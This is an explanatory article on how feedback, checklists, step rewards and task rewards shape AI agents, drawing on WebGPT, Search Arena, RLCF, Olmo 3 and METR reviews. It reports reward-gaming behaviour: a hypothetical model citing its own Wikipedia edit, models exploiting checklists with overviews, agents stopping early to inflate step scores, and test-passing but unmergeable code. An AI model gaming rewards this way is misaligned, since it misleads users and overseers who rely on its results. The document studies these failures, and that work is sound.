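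Nakano and colleagues warn that the rating procedure also rewards references that evaluators will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent what is on the web. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question. They tested it with questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrasing each in a sceptical, a neutral and a believing way. Believing questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to draw more inaccurate answers than the other two versions, though the researchers consider the sample too small for firm conclusions.

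The WebGPT paper also describes a worse possibility. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit. If it happened to do this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behavior, even if no demonstrator had done it, because the evaluator would see only a reference that looked reliable. WebGPT couldn't do this because its browser only sent searches to Bing and followed existing links. The ratings would not have prevented it.

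### Search Arena: citations as a cue

WebGPT's contractors had quotes in front of them and instructions to check each claim, which people using a search assistant usually lack. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes under these more ordinary conditions. Users of its website typed a question and saw answers with clickable citations from two anonymous models that had web access. They could vote at any point for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In seven weeks in 2025, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

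These voters had one advantage over hired evaluators because they had written the questions and knew what they meant by them. Their votes were also not random, since experts agreed with them 68% of the time on a sample of 100 conversations, excluding ties.

To find out what influenced the votes, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model. A positive coefficient means that users tended to prefer the answer with more of that feature. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer with a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's normalised scale would have about a 55% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched answer. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

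The researchers then checked whether the cited sources supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model match each claim with its source and label the source as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts validated a subset of these labels. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as much benefit as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

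Miroyan and colleagues stress that this result is a correlation. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind because they make more claims, so a preference for longer answers may explain part of both coefficients. For some of the irrelevant citations, the model had claimed slightly more than a related source supported, which a reader could easily overlook. Users also favoured answers that cited technical sites and community blogs, and marked down those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for questions about recent events.

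*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that citations themselves affect readers. In its randomised experiment, 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in its replies. The researchers attached zero, one or five citations after the chatbot had written each reply, so the citations could not reflect better research. People trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random links from other people's questions, though valid citations increased trust further. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one. Participants checked the citations in only 9.77% of the replies that had any.

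More expert readers may behave differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for length and content, they found that one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of its sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a second, much smaller dataset, people with doctoral training penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. The two projects differ in their voters, questions and statistical controls, so it is unclear why the effect of more citations reversed, but people evidently don't always prefer more of them. Hou and colleagues also tested four AI judges, whose preferences about citations differed from people's and from one another's,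 so these findings do not apply to AI feedback.

### Rating the report and rating the research

Search Arena collected votes but did not train an agent on them. Doing so would risk teaching the agent to add citations whether or not they supported its claims. WebGPT's procedure guards against this by having evaluators compare claims with quotes, which takes ten minutes per comparison. But even careful reading of the final report cannot correct for evidence the agent left out, because a report with accurate quotes can still come from one-sided research.

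People can also rate an agent's steps. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) presents a platform that shows two research agents' intermediate steps beside their final reports and lets people vote on both. In a trial with 17 annotators and 176 questions, GPT Researcher ranked first for its reports, but annotators approved of only 75% of the steps they rated, compared with over 90% for each of the other two agents. The researchers attribute this to how the steps were displayed. GPT Researcher runs several agents in parallel, and its step messages were brief, abstract and loosely ordered, while the agent whose reports ranked last showed its reasoning and actions in detail. The step votes may have measured how clearly each agent described its work more than how well it searched.

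## Checklists and plan ratings: feedback on requests with many parts

Raters of WebGPT and search assistants ended with one verdict on the whole answer. Requests to agents often contain several requirements, and the order of steps may also matter. A single verdict may not teach a model to handle all of this.

Suppose a user writes, "Plan Friday's team day in Leeds for 12 people. Keep it under 600 pounds, choose a venue with step-free access, include a vegetarian lunch, finish by 16:00, and tell me which booking to make first." Reply A is a friendly hour-by-hour plan that adds a canal walk. It meets four of the five requirements but ends at 17:00. Reply B is a plain list that meets all five. An evaluator who likes the walk and skims the times picks A.

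If evaluators often choose this way, training makes replies like A more likely. The preference signal records only that evaluators preferred A, not the late finish or the walk that made up for it. A reward model might still learn from thousands of comparisons that a reply should do everything the prompt asks, as long as evaluators usually check. Researchers have tested this by scoring each requirement separately and comparing the results with those of ordinary reward models.

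### Turning a request into a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Each checklist consists of yes/no questions about a response, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?" A response is acceptable only if the answer to every question is yes.

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to extract one from the request. The researchers got better results by first having four small models answer the request, with varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read these responses, listed the ways they could fail, and weighted each from 0 to 100 by importance. In a manual comparison on 50 requests, the researchers preferred these checklists 56% of the time and the directly extracted ones 38% of the time. They used the second method on 130,000 requests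 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

The model in training then wrote two responses to each request, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored both from 0 to 100 on every item. Because single scores vary, the researchers averaged 25 of them. Language models are bad at some checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. Where code could settle the question exactly, the large model wrote a program, and the researchers averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score. The total for a response is a weighted average:

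reward = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Suppose the judge gives reply A 95 on four items and 0 on the finish time, and gives reply B 90 on all five. With equal weights, A gets 76 and B gets 90. If the finish time has a weight of 20 and each of the other items has a weight of 100, A gets 90.5 and wins. Checklist scores are more detailed than a single preference, but high scores on other items can still offset a missed requirement.

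One alternative is to reward only responses that satisfy every item. *Rubrics to Tokens (2026)* explains that these all-or-nothing rewards are rare, while rewards for the share of items satisfied are ambiguous because different failures can produce the same score. For example, a model that meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, independently, would earn the all-or-nothing reward only 33% of the time.

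The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model on them with DPO. Despite its name, the method therefore did not use InstructGPT's reinforcement learning loop. In early trials, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which suggests that they were exploiting the checklist, so the researchers added an item to every list that requires a direct answer in a suitable tone, without off-topic material. Reply A's canal walk might lose points on that item.

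A language-model judge and the programs it wrote supplied the whole training signal, so this is AI feedback. No people compared or rated responses for this training, and human preferences could influence it only through the judge's earlier training.

### What the checklists changed

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could already follow instructions, and compared several ways of choosing the better response in each pair. Some used Skywork and ArmoRM, existing reward models that give a whole response one score. Another used the same 72B judge with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist.

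The table gives the results on five tests. FollowBench gives the model requests with one to five constraints, and its column shows how often the model satisfied all of them. InFoBench measures the share of requirements met, and IFEval covers constraints that a program can check. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model prefers the model's response over one from a version of GPT-4.

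| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval (strict) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge and programs with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

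Checklist training raised scores by about 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. On FollowBench, the gain was 1.2 points for requests with one constraint and 7.4 points for requests with five, though it did not rise steadily in between.

Training on overall scores also improved some results. Both reward models raised the model's InFoBench scores, and training with Skywork beat training with checklists on Arena-Hard and, by a wide margin, on AlpacaEval. But both reward models lowered scores on FollowBench and IFEval. As in the team-day example, training on Skywork's overall scores produced responses that judges liked more but that broke more of the stated constraints.

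The most informative comparison is with the judge that had no checklist, because the same model did the judging in both cases. Training on scores given without a checklist lowered the trained model's results on all five tests. The checklist version also used programs, but it still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them, so most of its advantage on that test seems to come from splitting the judgement into items.

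Without a checklist, the judge could give a bad response the same score as a good one. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork scored two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" too low, at 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6.

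Skywork was nevertheless better at predicting preferences. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a test of how well reward models identify the preferred response, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for checklists. A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train another model. The gap was wider on RewardBench's safety questions, where checklists scored 71.4% and Skywork scored 93.0%, and the researchers say checklists are no substitute for safety training.

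These results come from a small model trained on the judgements of a model ten times its size, and language models also grade most of the tests. The experiment included no human comparisons of the same responses, so it cannot show how well new human judgements would have worked, with or without a checklist.

People can contribute to such training by writing the criteria that a model applies, as experts did in two projects. *Autorubric* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on prompts with about seven criteria each. The number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on business tasks and reported gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on three agent tests outside its training. They work for Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the result, so independent replication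 would be valuable.

### Rating each step

A judge can use a checklist to test whether a written plan names the right first booking, but must also see the agent's actions to tell whether the agent made the bookings in that order. Researchers distinguish feedback on the final result (outcome supervision) from feedback on each step (process supervision).

OpenAI compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final outcome (outcome supervision) in mathematics in 2023. People labelled 800,000 steps in about 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these labels. The resulting system solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a set of difficult problems, and significantly outperformed outcome supervision. The reward model picked the best of several finished solutions, as in WebGPT's best-of-n selection. The result shows that human step labels help a system recognise good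 reasoning, but not that they teach a model to plan.

Step labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM (2026)* describes how later projects avoided them. Math-Shepherd, for instance, has a model finish a solution several times from a given step and rates the step by how often those attempts reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step could score 0.75. Rating steps is harder with agents because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* points out, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and this has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

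In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people with computer science degrees directly label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. A step got +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the mistake. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, though they could consult official solutions and labels from three language models.

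These labels show how much information an outcome reward leaves out. On τ²-Bench, a test of long conversations with tools, 47% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. But the share of correct steps can be misleading. The smallest model in the study completed the fewest tasks yet had a relatively high share, because it often stopped early when a task was difficult. Training an agent to maximise this share could teach it to do the same.

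Fan and colleagues then tested whether 20 language models could reproduce the human labels. The models marked steps as correct too often and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. Step scores still added useful information to outcome scores when the researchers used both to choose among several runs. However, the study used the human labels to test judges and did not train an agent on them.

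### Plan-RewardBench

A judge can also read a whole trajectory and assess its plan, tool calls and final answer together. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models and language models do this. The benchmark has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, each pair sharing the same task and tools. The tasks cover complex planning, recovery from errors, unsafe requests, and requests that the available tools don't help with.

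The researchers produced candidate runs by giving each task to several agents with different models, instructions and random settings. About 70% of the runs in the benchmark are unaltered. The rest contain deliberate faults, such as a dropped budget limit, a wrong sum or a repeated call after an error. Some edits change only the agent's text, not its tool calls, so the worse run looks almost as good as the better one. The researchers also controlled for length and formatting so that judges could not rely on them.

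A panel of language models scored each run from 1 to 5. The planning rubric covered whether the agent split the request into the necessary subtasks, chose the right tools and settings, reused information it already had, and gave a complete answer consistent with the tool results. A run that invented a tool result got the lowest score. The researchers paired strong runs with weaker ones and kept a pair only if a separate AI comparison confirmed the ranking.

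Two people independently judged 291 of these pairs. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for unsafe requests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is substantial, but it doesn't show whether they agreed with the AI labels. Plan-RewardBench therefore mainly measures how well a judge reproduces labels from other models.

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of judge. Scalar reward models score each run separately. Generative reward models are trained to compare two runs, often writing out their reasoning before they choose. General-purpose language models are prompted to make the same comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the judge with the highest average of each kind and for GPT-5. Guessing would give 50%.

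| Judge | Kind | Average | Single-turn planning, easy | Multi-turn planning, hard | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General-purpose model | 70.0 | 84.6 | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar reward model | 69.2 | 79.9 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | 66.5 | 75.2 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose model | 68.5 | 83.9 | 45.8 | 84.8 |

Most judges did worse on hard plans that developed over several user messages than on easy plans from a single message. No judge got more than 69% of the hard multi-turn pairs right, though there are only 73 of them, so chance could easily shift a score by six points. No judge led in every category, and the one with the best average was only slightly better than random guessing on unsafe requests.

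Long inputs also reduced accuracy, which was fairly stable below about 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that compared two runs at once had the steepest drop, probably because they had to process twice as much text. But scoring each run separately does not solve the problem. On runs with more than 30 turns, scalar reward models, which score each run separately, averaged only 52.0%, compared with 65.8% for language-model judges.

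When the user changed the request during a run, weaker judges often favoured a run that completed the original plan over one that followed the new instructions. If the train traveller lowered the limit from 80 to 60 pounds after the search, such a judge might still favour an agent that bought the 64-pound ticket. Judges also tended to prefer unnecessary tool calls to direct answers and to credit agents for repeating a failed call unchanged. An agent trained on these judgements could learn to make pointless calls.

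An imperfect judge can still improve results by choosing among several attempts. The researchers had an agent based on Qwen3-32B attempt each task in BFCL, a test of tool calling, four times. The first attempts scored 48.7 overall. When Qwen-Plus chose one of the four attempts at each task, the score rose to 55.1, about half the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. The agent did not change, so this result does not show that trajectory ratings can teach planning.

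### Where the ability to break down a task comes from

Pretraining data includes many recipes, repair guides and project plans, so a base model is trained on examples of tasks broken into steps before anyone rates its output. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that, with pretraining alone, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B met 74.8% of the requirements on InFoBench, close to the instruction-tuned version's 78.1%. But on FollowBench, the base version satisfied all the constraints only 38.8% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Later training evidently helped the model meet several constraints at once, but the comparison does not separate the effects of demonstrations, preferences and other rewards.

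Demonstrations can provide some of this ability. In the same study, fine-tuning the base model on WildChat conversations raised its FollowBench score to 55.8, while checklist training raised it to 51.7, though checklists did better on the other four tests. Planning also involves more than meeting constraints, and WebGPT, which learned to browse from demonstrations, gives more direct evidence about sequences of actions.

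Feedback can also improve written plans. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards (2025)* describes training a model to write research plans using criteria extracted automatically from scientific papers. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of their judgements. They also found that the new plans met 79.8% of the criteria, up from 73.8%, though they were lenient about criteria that a plan addressed imperfectly. The study used the experts' preferences to evaluate the model, not to train it. The experts judged only the written plans, so it remains unclear whether the plans would have worked.

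Among these studies, task rewards produced the largest measured gains in planning that an agent carries out. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy an item matching the user's description. Training on the final result alone raised the model's success rate from 21.5% to between 77% and 80%, depending on the algorithm.

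The researchers also derived rewards for individual steps without asking anyone to label them. They sorted runs by outcome and trained a second model with DPO to favour the better ones. Each step's reward then depended on how much more likely the second model was to take that action than the agent had been:

step reward = β × ln(probability under the second model / probability under the previous agent)

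An action that the second model considers twice as likely gets a positive reward, and one it considers half as likely gets an equal negative reward. Combining these rewards with the final result raised success to 86.5%, and runs became shorter. Task success can therefore teach an agent which steps to take without human preferences about those steps. But the agent started from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment does not show whether task rewards would have worked as well without that training.

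Together, these studies suggest that pretraining and demonstrations provide ways of breaking down a task, and that task rewards make an agent better at choosing and completing the steps. None of them isolates the effect of human preferences. To measure it, researchers could train three copies of one fine-tuned model, one on people's choices between plans, one on demonstrations, and one on task rewards, with similar effort for each. They would then have to carry out the plans each copy produces, because an evaluator can prefer a plan that fails at its second step.

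## Open training recipes: how much preference tuning adds to agent performance

The closest published evidence on what preference tuning adds to an agent comes from developers who save and test a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. The difference in score between consecutive checkpoints roughly measures what the stage between them contributed. Companies that sell access to their models seldom release the earlier checkpoints. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether later training makes models invent references, ran its main tests on open models because closed ones come without a base model for comparison.

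Tülu 3 includes checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on task rewards. A language model judged the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. The published scores cover knowledge, mathematics, code and chat, but not tool use, so they don't show how any stage affected agent performance. Olmo 3, a later open model from the same institute, comes with scores for each stage on three tests of tool use.

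### Olmo 3: better tool use without tools in the preference data

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes two models for everyday use, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both were first trained with SFT on about 2.15 million prompts. About 228,000 of these came with examples of tool use, in which other language models searched scientific papers or the web, or called simulated tools. The models were then trained with DPO on pairs of responses to about 260,000 prompts, and after that with reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code.

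The developers built these pairs without human comparisons. For many pairs, they took a response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as the preferred one and a response from a model about fifty times smaller as the rejected one, without having a model judge either. For other pairs, they had a GPT model judge several responses, made sure some came from weak models, and used the worst as the rejected one. Earlier attempts with mostly strong models had brought no improvement, probably because the two responses in a pair differed too little.

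The table lists tool-use scores for Olmo 3 and two 2026 projects, Davinci-Tool and Rufus-Air. BFCL tests whether a model chooses the right function and fills in the right values. LitQA2 has questions about scientific papers and SimpleQA has short factual questions, and models can use search tools on both. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Atlas has multi-step tasks that use real tool servers. BrowseComp, Seal-0 and HLE-Verified contain difficult questions for search agents.

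| Model and test | Source of preferences | Before preference tuning | After preference tuning | After later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BFCL | Models | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, LitQA2 | Models | 47.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, SimpleQA | Models | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, BFCL | Models | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, LitQA2 | Models | 38.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
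| Olmo 3 7B, SimpleQA | Models | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Davinci-Tool, τ²-Bench | Checks of the result | 85.1 | 88.2 | none |
| Davinci-Tool, BFCL (multi-turn) | Checks of the result | 60.6 | 62.8 | none |
| Davinci-Tool, MCP-Atlas | Checks of the result | 52.8 | 56.2 | none |
| Rufus-Air, BrowseComp | Existing reward model | 37.2 | 37.1 | none |
| Rufus-Air, Seal-0 | Existing reward model | 54.0 | 51.4 | none |
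| Rufus-Air, HLE-Verified | Existing reward model | 51.1 | 51.1 | none |

All six of Olmo 3's tool-use scores rose after DPO, by between 0.7 and 5.7 points. The preference data contained no prompts from the tool-use set, so the model must have improved in a more general way that also helped it use tools. The larger gains are less certain. LitQA2 has only 75 questions here, so 5.7 points is about four questions, and the 7B model lost almost all of its gain on that test during reinforcement learning.

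On BFCL, the test most narrowly focused on tool calls, DPO added 1.6 points to the 32B model's score and 0.7 to the 7B model's. The same stage raised the 32B model's score from 74.4 to 86.6 on MATH and from 42.2 to 69.7 on the chat test AlpacaEval. Preference tuning evidently improved this model's math and chat performance much more than its choice of functions and arguments.

A further experiment in *Olmo 3* suggests that comparisons can teach a model something that demonstrations cannot. A 7B reasoning model averaged 70.3 on a set of mostly reasoning and coding tests. Further SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones from a much weaker model, raised it to 72.9. The preferred responses were probably no better than the data the model had already learned from, so copying them did harm, but the contrast with the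 worse responses still provided a useful training signal.

### Davinci-Tool: comparing single decisions

Olmo 3's pairs compared whole replies, which give an agent little information about which action to take at a given moment. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, built pairs from single decisions. They started with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an instruction-following coding model, and fine-tuned it on 30,395 runs by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each run took place in a software environment that a program could reset to an earlier state, and the researchers kept only runs whose results passed a check.

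To create a preference pair, the researchers had the fine-tuned agent attempt a task and picked points along its run. At each point, they restored the environment to that state, had the agent propose alternative actions, and let it finish the task from each one. A program then checked the outcomes. If one action led to success and another to failure, the two became a pair, and DPO made the successful action more likely. In the train example, the run could restart just after the timetable search. The agent might buy the 64-pound ticket in one branch and the 92-pound ticket in the other, and only the first would pass the check.

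This is preference tuning in form, but the labels come from checking results rather than from the preferences of a person or a judge model, so they miss whatever the check leaves out. The labels also depend on the agent's later steps. Since each branch runs only once, a sensible action can be labeled as rejected because of a later mistake.

Most of the improvement came from SFT on demonstrations, which raised the score from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-Bench, from 30.4 to 60.6 on multi-turn BFCL, and from 16.9 to 52.8 on MCP-Atlas. DPO on 1,150 preference pairs then added 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points respectively, which is 7% to 9% of the total gain on each test. The researchers used 89 MCP-Atlas tasks, so a gain of 3.4 points there means three more tasks completed.

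The gains from DPO were also uneven. On τ²-Bench, the retail score rose by 6.1 points while the telecom score didn't change. On BFCL, the score rose by 8 points for requests that leave out a necessary detail but fell by 1.5 for requests that need a missing function. The improvement on incomplete requests is the most useful of these for the train booking, since an agent that lacks a detail should ask for it rather than guess.

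There were 26 times as many demonstrations as preference pairs, and SFT left fewer failures for DPO to fix, so these figures don't prove that comparisons are a weak form of training. But the choice of demonstrations clearly mattered more than the DPO stage did. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on Toucan-1.5M, a much larger public dataset, it scored 7.4 points lower on τ²-Bench and 30.3 points lower on MCP-Atlas than with their own data.

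### Longer recipes with agent training: Rufus-Air and Thomson

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that ends with RLHF. The developers started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters. They applied SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of agent training on general tools, coding and search. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily the model could exploit each reward. They considered the preference reward the riskiest, so they used it last and briefly.

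The stage used RLHF methods but no new human judgements. The developers took about 76,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human preferences, but ignored the recorded preferences and scored responses with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. On the three search tests, two scores stayed about the same and one fell by 2.6 points.

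Chang and colleagues considered using agent prompts in this stage but decided against it because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. When they tried HelpSteer3, a dataset with longer and more varied instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. This agrees with the Plan-RewardBench results, in which scalar reward models did little better than chance on long runs. RLHF may have added nothing to Rufus-Air's search because its developers, with good reason, left agent tasks out of RLHF training.

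The training stages that used agent tasks did improve agent scores. Training on general tools raised the score on τ²-Bench's retail tasks from 74.0 to 83.8 and on MCP-Atlas from 35.0 to 42.8. Search training added 3.0 to 5.4 points on the search tests. Coding-agent training, which the developers ended when their compute budget ran out, added only 1.4 and 2.2 points on its two tests.

Thomson Reuters also trained Thomson, its model for legal, tax and journalistic work, on agent tasks (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026). The training started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that could already follow instructions and reason. Training for tool use ranged from correcting local errors to reinforcement learning on whole research tasks.

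The finished model scored 85.7 on a benchmark of legal agent tasks, compared with 70.6 for Qwen3.5-397B. It scored 89.1 on general agent tasks, compared with 85.5, and 39.9 on coding, down from 43.9. These differences come from the whole recipe, including further training on new text, so they do not measure how much any one stage contributed.

### Training on task results

Task rewards have produced far larger gains than those in the table, at least in the environments where the agents trained. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained open instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 families on five kinds of task at once: doing household chores in a text game, shopping in WebShop, and working with a database, a knowledge graph and an operating system.

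Training on several long tasks creates problems that training on single replies does not. Some runs take much longer than others, so processors sit idle if training waits for the slowest one. AgentRL therefore collects runs and updates the model in parallel. Tasks also differ in length and difficulty, so an agent may improve quickly on one and hardly at all on another. To address this, AgentRL normalises the training signal separately for each task. To keep the agent exploring, it also lets a slightly older copy of the agent choose some of the actions in a run, which leads to situations the current copy might never reach.

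The trained models scored higher on these tasks than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all general models used as released. One model trained on all five tasks did about as well as five models trained on one task each. The comparison with GPT-5 shows how much practice in a particular environment helps, but not that the trained model is a better agent in general. AgentRL also reports that the training helped on BFCL, which was not among the training tasks.

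Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured such transfer more systematically. They trained each copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, in one of five environments and tested it in all five. On average, a copy gained 41 points in the environment it was trained in and about 3 points in the other four. The original model scored 28.6 on WebShop. The copy trained on WebShop scored 86.5 there, while the copy trained on BabyAI, a grid-world simulator, scored 10.3.

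An average gain of 3 points in unfamiliar environments is close to what DPO added in Olmo 3 and Davinci-Tool. The tests differ, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the advantage of task rewards comes from practice with a particular set of tools and rules. A developer who knows where an agent will work can train it on the tools and rules it will use there. But if the agent will encounter unfamiliar booking sites, gains measured on the training site will overstate its improvement. Xi and colleagues also found that training in several environments, in sequence or mixed together, gave better overall results.

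How well task rewards work also depends on earlier training. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without prior SFT in agents that work with images. Without SFT, it was common from the start for every use of a tool in a group of attempts to lead to a wrong answer, and the model settled on one narrow way of solving problems. GRPO needs some successful attempts to learn from, so the agent first needs demonstrations that make success possible.

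### What multi-turn reinforcement learning improves

A higher success rate could mean that the agent chooses better actions throughout, or that it copes better when things go wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by comparing models before and after training with GRPO on coding, tool calling, database queries and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole.

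For the coding task and FrozenLake, the researchers could also score individual actions. They gave both versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the same situation and history and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored each FrozenLake move by its exact calculated value and each coding action by the share of unit tests the code passed at that step. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of situations in the coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.33 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10.

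The trained model had a clear advantage after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model made a better next choice than the original model in 67.3% of cases in the coding task and 65.7% in FrozenLake. It then completed the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original model. Its advantage also grew towards the end of long runs. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, the benefit of training shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

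A likely reason is that mistakes in these coding exercises have few consequences. An agent can submit a rough program, read which tests failed and repair it, and it still earns the full reward if the final version works. Training on the final result therefore doesn't discourage the rough first attempt. An agent with the same habit would lose money if it bought the wrong non-refundable ticket, and Zhu and colleagues warn about tasks with irreversible actions, such as financial transactions and database changes.

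The step-by-step results come from a small model and two tasks, so they may not hold for larger agents. The trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one even when both had many attempts at each task, so the results don't mean that training only brought out what the model could already do. In contrast, the earlier mathematics experiment with single answers found that training reduced the number of problems solved at least once. The dispute over whether such training creates ability may therefore have a different answer for long runs.

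Rewarding each move by its exact value made the agent's performance on FrozenLake more stable when turns were scarce. Such values can't be calculated on BFCL, and methods that estimate credit for individual steps did no better than GRPO there. Zhu and colleagues had more success by varying the number of turns allowed during training, a simpler change that improved results across different turn limits and reduced the decline in the quality of single actions.

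Davinci-Tool's pairs also compare single decisions, but they would not fully solve this problem. The label depends on whether the run eventually succeeded, so a careless action that the agent later repairs can still be labeled as preferred. An evaluator who saw both actions could rate the careless one lower if they understood the task well enough to notice the carelessness.

### What reviewers notice and tests miss

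Software provides the best evidence that people notice faults in agents' work that automatic checks miss. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with reviewers' judgements of the same code. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood. The reviewers found formatting errors, poor code quality and too few new tests. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

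In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 solutions written by AI agents. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses tests to decide whether a solution works. To check how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

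The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The result still matters for training because an agent rewarded only for passing tests gets the same reward for a passing solution whether or not the maintainers would accept it.

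Maintainers' verdicts could supply the missing information as a preference signal, but METR used them to evaluate agents, not train them. These verdicts would be costly to collect, and the 68% approval rate for accepted human work shows they are noisy. They also cover only what a reviewer can see in the finished code.

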